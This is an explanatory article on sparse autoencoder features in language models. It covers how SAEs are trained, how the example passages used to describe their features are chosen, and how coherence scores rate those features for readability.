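# Sparse Autoencoder Features as Human-Readable Concepts in Language Models, and How Their Readability Is Scored

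## What a sparse autoencoder produces, and what a set of concepts would have to do

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of another network, usually a language model, to rewrite them in a form people can read. At every point in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. The SAE re-expresses this list as a combination of units called features. There are often many thousands of features, but only a small fraction are active at once. Many of them respond to something a person could name, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or references to court cases.

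If such features are the concepts a model uses, researchers could monitor a model for worrying concepts, or change its behavior by strengthening or weakening a concept. But this is far from certain, because a feature can have an obvious meaning and still fail to activate in many of the cases that meaning covers, or play no part in what the model does.

### From tokens to polysemantic neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation in between as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes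 each token separately. Both parts compute something from the current vector and add the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. It may come from the residual stream or from the hidden units inside an MLP, which are the model's neurons. "Activation" also means how strongly a single unit fires. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers.

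Nobody should expect the seventeenth number in the residual stream to stand for anything. One could rotate all of its axes, rotate the weights that read from it and write to it in the same way, and get a model with identical behavior. Neurons are a better bet, because each neuron passes its own input through a nonlinear function, and this gives training some reason to line meanings up with individual neurons. Often it does not happen. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit of this kind, which responds to several unrelated things, is polysemantic; a unit with one meaning is monosemantic. (How common polysemantic neurons really are became a live question again in 2026.)

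One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in networks small enough to inspect. In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five artificial input properties, of differing importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbors, but this interference is infrequent when each property is rarely present.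 Large models can fit many more directions with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that if a model stores two concepts in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the model has a dimension for each. Bricken and colleagues found another cause in how language models learn. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally likely contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts,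 the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore tends to produce the neuron with two meanings, because it gives the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues therefore stopped trying to build models whose neurons each have one meaning, and turned to decomposing the activations of trained models.

### The autoencoder step by step

Write x for an activation. The SAE first computes a strength for every feature, and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

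f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The matrix W_e has one row per feature. To get a feature's strength, the SAE multiplies x by that row, adds the feature's bias from b_e, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W_d has one column per feature, and this column is the feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b_d. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

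loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, here the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total strength of the active features; the constant λ sets its weight. Neither term specifies what any feature should mean. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, the number of features is the dictionary's width, and the average number active on a token is L0. Designers usually fix the length of each direction at one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without activating fewer features.

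Suppose a sparse autoencoder has three features for activations made of two numbers. The feature directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, and the biases are zero. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products with these rows are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving strengths of (2, 0, 0), so the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0) even though there are more features than dimensions.

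Now suppose the model writes the first concept at strength 3 and the second at strength 1, so that the activation is (2.5, 0.87). The products are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so only the first feature fires. The second concept is also present, but the stronger first concept pushed its product below zero. An exact sparse answer exists, (3, 1, 0), but this encoder does not find it. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

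### What L1, TopK and JumpReLU change

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage, in which the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly its features are present. With λ = 0.5, the loss for the activation (2, 0) is 1.0 if the first feature's strength is 2, the correct value, but about 0.94 if it is 1.75, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

TopK, the rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), drops the penalty. The SAE keeps the k largest products for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the sparsity directly. For example, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses k = 64 on two small open models. In the 2024 paper's comparison, at a fixed L0 of 128 and equal squared error, TopK reconstructions disturbed the language model's predictions less than those from other rules.

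In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used a different method, JumpReLU. Each feature has its own threshold, which is learned in training. The feature outputs zero if the product is below the threshold and the unchanged product if it is above. The penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, so in the example above, a feature that fires can output the full 2 without increasing the penalty. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no slope for training to follow, so they substituted an artificial slope near the threshold. JumpReLU rebuilt activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B more accurately than TopK at the same sparsity.

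The activation function helps determine when a feature is inactive. With TopK, a feature can be inactive because other features were stronger on the same token, while with JumpReLU it is inactive whenever its own signal is weak. In either case, the concept may still be present in the text.

### Why "basis" is a loose word here

People often call an SAE's features a concept basis, meaning a set of nameable units for describing a model's activations. In linear algebra, a basis of the plane has exactly two vectors, and every point has exactly one set of coordinates. A dictionary usually has more directions than dimensions, so the coordinates are not unique. The three directions in the example add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the point they rebuild. The strengths (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) all rebuild (2, 0), and only the sparsity rule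 selects (2, 0, 0) over the other two.

That determines the strengths for a given dictionary, but not which dictionary to use. Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify the model's own directions, because different dictionaries can account for the same activations. There may be no single right level of sparsity either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) varied the sparsity penalty and found that accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence against one correct decomposition. Width matters too, since a feature in a narrow dictionary may split into several more specific ones in a wider dictionary.

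### A definition of "concept", and five tests

If the mathematics does not determine which concepts to use, we need an outside standard. In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) start from a deliberately minimal definition of a concept as a function that takes an activation h and returns a number, where a positive number means that the concept is active. A person or a language model may separately attach a description to the function, before or after someone finds it. Three quite different tools fit this definition.

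| Tool | Number it returns for an activation h | Where the meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | the neuron's own entry in h | someone reads the text on which it fires |
| SAE feature | ReLU(v·h + b), with v and b learned from unlabeled activations | someone reads the text on which it fires |
| TCAV classifier | v·h + b, with v and b learned from labeled examples | a researcher chooses the concept in advance |

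TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is a 2018 method in which a researcher collects examples with and without a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's score then serves as the concept.

The attraction of the definition is that one can put all three tools through the same measurements. But it excludes almost nothing: a direction chosen at random also turns activations into numbers. A richer definition has its own trouble. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a model's features as properties humans understand, and decided against it on the ground that a model might discover something, in protein chemistry for example, that humans do not understand yet. For someone deciding whether to treat a set of SAE features as concepts, it makes more sense to keep the thin definition and ask for evidence on top of it. Five tests cover most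 of what people expect when they use the word:

1. The feature is readable: a person who looks at the text on which it fires can grasp what it stands for.
2. It fires on all the cases its meaning covers. The share of such cases on which it does fire is its sensitivity.
3. It has one meaning, at weak activations as well as strong ones.
4. It reappears when somebody repeats the training from a different random start.
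5. The model uses it, so that changing the feature changes the output in the way its meaning predicts.

Bricken and colleagues carried out nearly all of this program on four hand-picked features, for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters). Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired, and 98 percent of those on which it fired strongly. At the weakest activations the share was only 25 percent. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. In a second model, trained from a different random start, a separate SAE had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. Finding a match in a second model is a stricter test than finding one by retraining the SAE on the same model.

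The feature's sensitivity was weaker than its specificity. In a sample of Arabic text, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the definite article, but a different Arabic feature did. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated at 0.74 with a simple character-based test for Arabic. The corresponding correlations were 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, though Bricken and colleagues mostly attributed the base64 result to their test, which also accepted other kinds of code. They could measure misses only because text in these four categories can be recognized by its characters. Nobody can write such a test for most features; their example is text about fantasy games. They also gave specificity priority over sensitivity because specificity rules out polysemantic units. That was a reasonable choice for their purpose, and much of the later work on scoring features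 also favors specificity.

### The results of 2023

The hope that SAE features might serve as concepts goes back to two papers from autumn 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of various widths on 8 billion of its MLP activations, focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, and set aside 460 of these that never or almost never fired.

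The comparison of features with neurons relied mainly on human judgment. One team member rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He interpreted each one and scored the interpretation out of 14, based on his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the tokens that activated the feature or neuron and the tokens it made more likely. Earlier work had looked mostly at the passages that activate a feature or neuron most strongly, where many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept. He therefore scored 412 groups of examples from across the range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not even form a hypothesis.

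The single rater was also an author, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Other results also favored the features. Given a description of a feature, Anthropic's model Claude correctly identified which tokens the feature promoted 74 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. And when Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it normally gets from the MLP. But the rating scale did not account for text that fit a feature's interpretation but failed to activate it. A feature that fired on only a tenth of all Arabic text, and on nothing else, could have received full marks.

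Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual stream of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with several layers. To compare SAE features with alternatives, they used an automatic procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 read five passages on which a feature fired strongly and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation, token by token, on five more such passages and five random ones. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. With 150 features per method, SAE features scored higher than the residual stream's own axes, random directions, and two standard statistical decompositions (principal and independent component analysis).

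The SAE's lead was large in the early layers, but by layer 4 it had disappeared against independent component analysis, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage over any of the other methods. Scores also dropped considerably when the test used only random passages, though SAE features stayed ahead. The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary, not selected for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The dictionaries also missed some of the information in the activations. Replacing the real activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

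Their main example was a feature that fired almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s", which is the effect an apostrophe feature should have. It did not fire on every apostrophe, though, and other features fired on the ones in words like "we'll" and "don't".

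## Collecting the examples that activate a feature

Training determines a feature's direction and when it fires, but does not name the feature. To find out what it might stand for, researchers collect text on which it fires and look for what the examples have in common. The person or language model describing the feature usually sees only a few dozen short passages, so the description depends heavily on how researchers pick them.

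Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through open models such as Gemma 2 9B, 256 tokens at a time, and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it activated, marked the activating tokens and their activation strengths, and asked another language model for a short description of the feature.

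Many researchers rank passages by how strongly the feature activates at its peak in each one, and favor the highest-ranked. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) mostly uses the strongest examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing features, uses only the strongest examples and takes them from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores examples for many SAEs.

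| Source | Text searched | Text shown around the firing token | Examples per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 4 tokens on each side | 49, from strong to silent |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 32 tokens in all | 40 |
| Tian and colleagues | 2 million tokens | 10 tokens on each side | 10 strongest, plus 5 drawn in proportion to strength |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | Neuronpedia's stored examples | up to 18 tokens on each side | up to 12 strongest |

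These settings matter because, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), pipeline choices are the main source of variance in the scores of automatic descriptions.

### Why the strongest examples look best

Consider a hypothetical feature that fires on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, with a maximum strength of 10. As is common, its strong firings fit its apparent meaning better than its weak ones.

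| Strength | Tokens | Share that fit the apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 10 | 100 | 100% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 400 | 90% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1,500 | 60% |
| 0 to 2.5 | 8,000 | 25% |

For the same feature, the share of examples that fit depends on how they are sampled. All of the 20 strongest examples fit, compared with 69 percent of a sample drawn equally from the four bands. The share is about 47 percent when the chance of picking a token is proportional to its strength, and 34 percent in a plain random sample of the firings.

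Researchers use all of these rules or close variants. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests descriptions on five passages from each of four equally wide bands of activation strength. When a band has too few passages, more of the strongest ones fill the gap, which can skew the sample toward strong activations again. *DECODE* (2026) also takes five examples from each of four groups, but its groups are quantiles, which hold equal numbers of examples. In the invented case, equally wide bands would give 69 percent and quantiles 34 percent.

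Early work on SAEs included the first analyses by activation strength. Bricken and colleagues had features rated across eleven evenly spaced intervals of strength and found that the higher intervals fit the interpretations better, as with the Arabic feature. They suggested that a feature might lie at a slight angle to the direction the SAE should have found, which would cause errors mainly at low strengths.

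In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They took roughly 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features and had another Claude model grade how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. One feature fired strongly almost only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but weakly on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. They suggested that activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, that the weak cases might be related ideas, that the SAE might have separated its features badly, or that the description might be slightly wrong. A weak activation can also belong to a second meaning of the feature. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weak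 matches, because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median activation of the Golden Gate feature counts as irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own scale. Readers could easily miss this because Anthropic showed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength without saying how few activations fell in the upper ones.

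The right view depends on how the feature is used. For someone who wants to turn a feature up to change what a model writes, the strongest activations may be enough. For someone who wants an alarm to sound whenever the feature fires, the median matters a great deal. A discussion under the post suggests setting the alarm to ignore anything below half the maximum. In the invented example, this raises the share of fitting tokens from 34 to 92 percent but keeps only 460 of the 3,360 fitting tokens on which the feature fired.

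The decline at low activation strengths also appears in newer work. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions became less accurate toward the lower deciles, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports the same decline with methods that need no descriptions.

Across more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions were better on average when the describer saw examples from the full range of activation strengths instead of only the strongest, but this was not true of every feature. They compared descriptions by asking a judge to tell passages that activate a feature from passages that don't. From its strongest examples, one feature seemed to stand for buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, and the judge was right 74 percent of the time. Examples from the full range produced a description that also covered "buff" and the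 name "Buffy", and accuracy rose to 93 percent. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to 89 percent accuracy, while the full range made the description less clear and led to 54 percent, barely better than guessing. The average advantage of the full range was visible only because the test passages also came from every decile, since the narrow descriptions would have looked fine if the judge had seen only strong examples.

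### How much text to show, and which tokens to mark

This kind of language model processes text from left to right, so a feature's activation on a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. A window with ten tokens on either side therefore shows only ten of the earlier tokens that might have caused the activation, although the model may have processed more than a hundred. If the cause is further back, the reader will see no pattern or the wrong one.

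Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text. Changing the length hardly affected their typical scores, which suggests that length matters little for most features, but those scores could hide a minority for which it matters. Tian and colleagues ran the shortened passages through the model without the surrounding text and found that many features no longer fired. This check takes little compute and directly shows whether the reader has seen enough text.

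The rule for marking tokens also affects what people see. *SAEVerbalizer* marks tokens on which the feature reaches at least 60 percent of its maximum in the passage. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, sets the threshold at 1 percent of the feature's highest recorded strength, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Under the 60 percent rule, a token on which the feature fires at half its maximum in the passage looks the same as one on which it doesn't fire.

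### The same unit on different corpora

The clearest warning about the choice of corpus comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which predates SAEs for language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although it is an entry in the model's final activation and not a hidden unit of an MLP. For each neuron, they looked up the ten sentences that gave it the highest values.

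The top sentences for neuron 221 differed by dataset. In questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists alone would have looked like good evidence that the neuron had a simple meaning.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions, but in only 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

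Part of the explanation is that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbors and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the neighbors differ from one corpus to another. Human judgment also played a part. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets.

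SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's 768 numbers. Each of those numbers has some value for every sentence, so there is always a top ten, whereas an SAE feature is zero for most text. But the risk remains. If a corpus never mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest examples for the bridge feature would presumably be other landmarks, and a reader would name it differently.

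When Paulo and colleagues switched from one large web corpus to another, the median accuracy of their descriptions rose only from 74 to 76 percent. But scores can stay level while individual features receive different descriptions. BERT's neurons, for example, showed patterns on each corpus. A stricter test is to describe a feature using examples from one corpus and check the description on another, as in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*.

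The interpretability company Goodfire argued that ordinary neurons are much more interpretable than people had assumed. In November 2026, testingthewaters replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that such a result depends heavily on the prompts and documents used to obtain it. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation should hold on unfamiliar text. The post proposes tests on gibberish, system prompts, strange tokens that trigger odd behavior, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It contains no experiments, so it does not show that Goodfire's result would fail on such text. The same concern applies to SAE features, especially ones meant to detect misuse, since ordinary web text may contain few examples of it.

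### Text on which the feature is silent

To test a description, researchers also need passages on which the feature does not fire. Drawing them at random is easy, but most features fire on less than 0.1 percent of a corpus, so random passages tend to be unrelated to the feature, and a judge can reject them with even a vague description. Paulo and colleagues note that researchers cannot use random passages to tell whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word rarely appears in them.

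Harder negatives help with this. For a feature that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, Bricken and colleagues included passages with "the" in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate a similar feature as negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* uses ten negatives with zero activation and ten near misses.

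Random negatives also hide cases where a feature fails to activate on its concept. If a concept occurs in one passage out of 1,000, ten random passages have only about a 1 percent chance of including it. A feature could miss half of the passages that contain the concept, and the test would almost never reveal it.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how well a neuron's activation in an image model correlates with the presence of the described concept across a whole dataset. Human ratings for every image would have cost about $600 per neuron, so they used a cheap model to guess which images contained the concept. They made an image more likely to be selected if the model gave it a high guess or it activated the neuron strongly, and most likely if both were true. To correct for this bias, they weighted each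 rating by p/q, where p is the image's chance of selection under uniform sampling and q is its actual chance. The method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for similar accuracy. It also raises the chance of selecting images that contain the concept but don't activate the neuron, which selecting by activation strength alone cannot do.

If examples are weighted to restore their natural frequencies, a description could score well by nearly always predicting that the feature won't fire. Bricken and colleagues tried such weights on text, where their features typically fired on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to tokens on which the feature did not fire.

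The proportions of the test set also need to be reported. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gives SAEBench settings in which a judge sees two of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, two drawn in proportion to activation strength, and ten random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same benchmark but reports two of the strongest passages, ten drawn in proportion to strength, and two random ones. If the feature is silent on the random passages, a judge who always answers "silent" gets ten out of 14 right with the first mixture and two out of 14 with the second.

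### What the feature promotes

These examples all show a feature's input side, the text that makes it fire. One can also examine the output side by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which estimates how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Bricken and colleagues gave their describer the tokens whose scores the feature raises and lowers most, along with the passages.

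Some features are much easier to understand from their effect on the model's output than from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. Its description, based on these passages, scored only 0.6. Someone who looked only at the passages might dismiss this feature as unreadable.

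### The features that drop out

A feature with too few examples usually receives no score. Bricken and colleagues set aside about a tenth of their main dictionary for this reason, and the share can be much larger in wide dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which roughly 2, 35 and 65 percent, respectively, never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these features may never fire on anything, but others may just be rare. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37 percent chance of not firing in such a sample.

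The corpus and the context length also affect whether a feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary never fired on their 10 million tokens, which they processed in 256-token contexts. The figure fell to 5 percent with the 1,024-token contexts used in training, and to 1 percent with 256-token contexts from a corpus closer to the training data.

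Other features drop out because they need more context than the window allows. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if they could find 15 examples and it still fired on at least 90 percent of the shortened passages. This excluded between about a third and 79 percent of features, depending on the dictionary. They needed the filter to tell a real miss from an effect of the shortening, but they acknowledge that it may favor simpler features.

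Published averages therefore describe only the features that remain. This is a particular problem when comparing dictionaries of different widths, because wider ones tend to lose more features. If 79 percent drop out, even a perfect average score covers only about a fifth of the dictionary.

### What to report about the examples

A report on a feature should state:

- the corpus, the number of tokens searched, and whether the SAE's training data resembled it;
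- how much context the model had, how much text the reader saw, and whether the feature still fires on that text alone;
- how many examples the reader saw, the rule for choosing them, and what share of all firings falls in each band of strength;
- the strength at which a token counts as active;
- the number and source of the negatives, and whether any of them contain the concept;
- whether the examples behind the description are separate from those in the test, and whether the description holds on a second corpus;
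- which tokens the feature promotes;
- how often the feature fires, and, for an average over many features, what share of the dictionary dropped out and why.

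## Scoring how coherent the top-activating tokens are

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read examples of each. One shortcut is to take the tokens that activate a feature most strongly and compute how similar they are to one another. A feature whose top tokens are "north", "west" and "east" scores high and will probably be easy for a person to name, while one with "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician" scores low. Li and colleagues developed several coherence scores of this kind and tested them against human ratings. The scores take very little compute and need no written description of the feature, but what anyone can learn from them is limited because they depend only on a short list of words.

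### The idea comes from topic models

A topic model is a statistical method for finding themes in a collection of documents. It represents each theme as a list of words with probabilities, and each document as a mixture of themes. Users of topic models, much like users of SAEs, have to decide whether each list means anything.

Developers first judged topic models by how well they predicted unseen documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) ran large user studies and found that models that predict better can have less meaningful topics. In one task, people saw a topic's top words mixed with one word from another topic and had to pick out the intruder, which is easier when the topic is more coherent. An SAE with a lower training loss may likewise have less meaningful features, because the loss contains only reconstruction error and sparsity.

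User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers turned to automatic scores. Two early ones, UCI (2009) and UMass (2011), count how often a topic's top words occur together in a body of text. Li and colleagues applied both to SAE features and neurons, and added two scores that compare the words' embeddings, the vectors a language model looks up for each token.

Later work gave this borrowing some theoretical support. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from a model of how a document gets its embedding, here a single vector for the whole text. They assume that the embedding D is a sum of topic directions (the columns of a matrix W), each multiplied by a strength that cannot be negative, plus random noise with variance σ². They also assume that the total strength follows an exponential distribution with rate β, and that all mixtures of topics are equally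 likely in advance. The most probable strengths a are then the ones that minimize

‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n)

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with an L1 penalty, where λ = 2σ²β. The derivation holds only if the topics' strengths are independent, which is doubtful for real themes such as politics and law.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better understood as themes that combine to explain a text than as units with one meaning each. Their experiments used one vector per document, so the conclusion may not apply to SAEs that work token by token. They also merged features into between 50 and 500 broader topics before scoring them, so the scores describe groups of features rather than single features. On five text collections, a language model judge found the intruder in 54 percent of trials with 50 topics, compared with 45 percent for the best competing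 method and 17 percent for guessing. With 500 topics, the judge found it in 40 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent for the best competing method. These results support using SAEs to find themes in documents.

### Choosing the ten tokens

A coherence score needs a list of words for each feature. Li and colleagues made two lists, one for the text that activates the feature and one for the text that the feature promotes.

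For the input side, they ran text through the model and recorded how strongly the feature fired on every token. They kept the tokens with high activations, then removed each word in the surrounding context in turn to see which ones caused those activations. Suppose a feature fires at strength 6 on "patient" in a sentence about a hospital. If removing "hospital" lowers the strength to 2 and removing "the" lowers it to 5.9, then "hospital" contributes much more to the activation than "the". The final list holds the ten tokens with the largest activations or the largest contributions to them.

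This step makes the score depend partly on context. A feature for "the" in machine learning papers would look like a feature for "the" in any text if the score used only a list of firing tokens.

For the output side, they set the model's activation so that the feature was highly active and the others were not, and took the tokens the model then gave the highest probability. This list depends on the feature's direction and the model's weights, and requires no text on which the feature fires.

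The method's main practical advantage is that it can cover a lot of text. Li and colleagues ran their tests on ten batches of 256 sentences, each 128 tokens long, or 327,680 tokens in all. They put the limit at about 20 samples per concept for a human rater and about 100 for methods in which a language model reads examples. In one of their cases, a feature fired on various expressions in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, but GPT-4 saw only a few examples and described the feature as mathematical symbols and markup. It then predicted poorly where the feature would fire. The top tokens from the larger sample covered more of what the feature responded to.

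### Four ways to measure similarity

Given two tokens x and y from the list, the four similarity formulas are:

UCI(x, y) = log [ (P(x, y) + ε) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

UMass(x, y) = log [ (P(x, y) + ε) / P(y) ]

EmbDist(x, y) = −‖e(x) − e(y)‖

EmbCos(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(y)‖)

P(x) is the frequency of x in the corpus, P(x, y) is the frequency with which x and y occur together, and ε is a small number that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. The vector e(x) is the embedding of token x. The feature's score is the average over all pairs of tokens in its list, so a list of ten tokens is averaged over 45 pairs.

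UCI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose that in a corpus of 1,000 passages, "carbon" occurs in 20, "dioxide" in 10, and both in 10. Ignoring ε throughout, UCI is log(0.01 / 0.0002), or about 3.9. If "north" occurs in 50 passages, "west" in 40, and both in 2, UCI is 0 because chance alone would produce 2 shared passages, even though the words are clearly related. UMass is the log of the fraction of passages containing the second word that also contain the first. It is 0 for "carbon" and "dioxide", the highest possible value, and about −3.0 for "north" and "west".

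Among the 200 units that Li and colleagues scored, one fired on words for geographical directions. It ranked first by EmbCos and third by a score based on GPT-4's description, but 172nd by UCI. A passage often mentions only one direction, so the words rarely occur together.

The embedding formulas avoid this problem because they compare the words' vectors directly. If "north", "west" and "east" have a cosine of 0.7 with one another, the average over the three pairs is 0.7. Adding a stray word with a cosine of 0.2 to each of them creates three more pairs and lowers the average to (3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.45. In a list of ten words, one such stray word affects only nine of the 45 pairs, so the score falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

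EmbDist and EmbCos can rank pairs of vectors differently because distance also depends on the vectors' lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, but their EmbDist is −2. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and an EmbDist of about −1.4. The second pair is therefore more similar by EmbDist, even though its vectors are perpendicular.

### Whether the scores are reliable

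A useful score should change little when someone repeats the measurement. Li and colleagues sampled 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from the middle layer of Pythia-70M and scored each twice. They required a correlation of at least 0.9 between the two runs, a common minimum in psychological testing. All the coherence scores passed, as expected, because a fixed formula always gives the same result for the same text. The GPT-4 score fell short, probably because of randomness in the model's answers.

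Consistency across different samples of text is a harder test. For this they used Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic for whether the parts of a test agree:

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances within each subset / variance of the total score)

J is the number of subsets. If every subset ranks the features in the same way, the total score varies much more than its parts, and alpha is close to 1. Li and colleagues again required an alpha of 0.9, and dropped UCI and UMass because they fell short. On the input side, EmbDist reached 0.98 and EmbCos 0.97. On the output side, both embedding scores reached 1.00, as expected, because the output lists do not depend on the sample of text.

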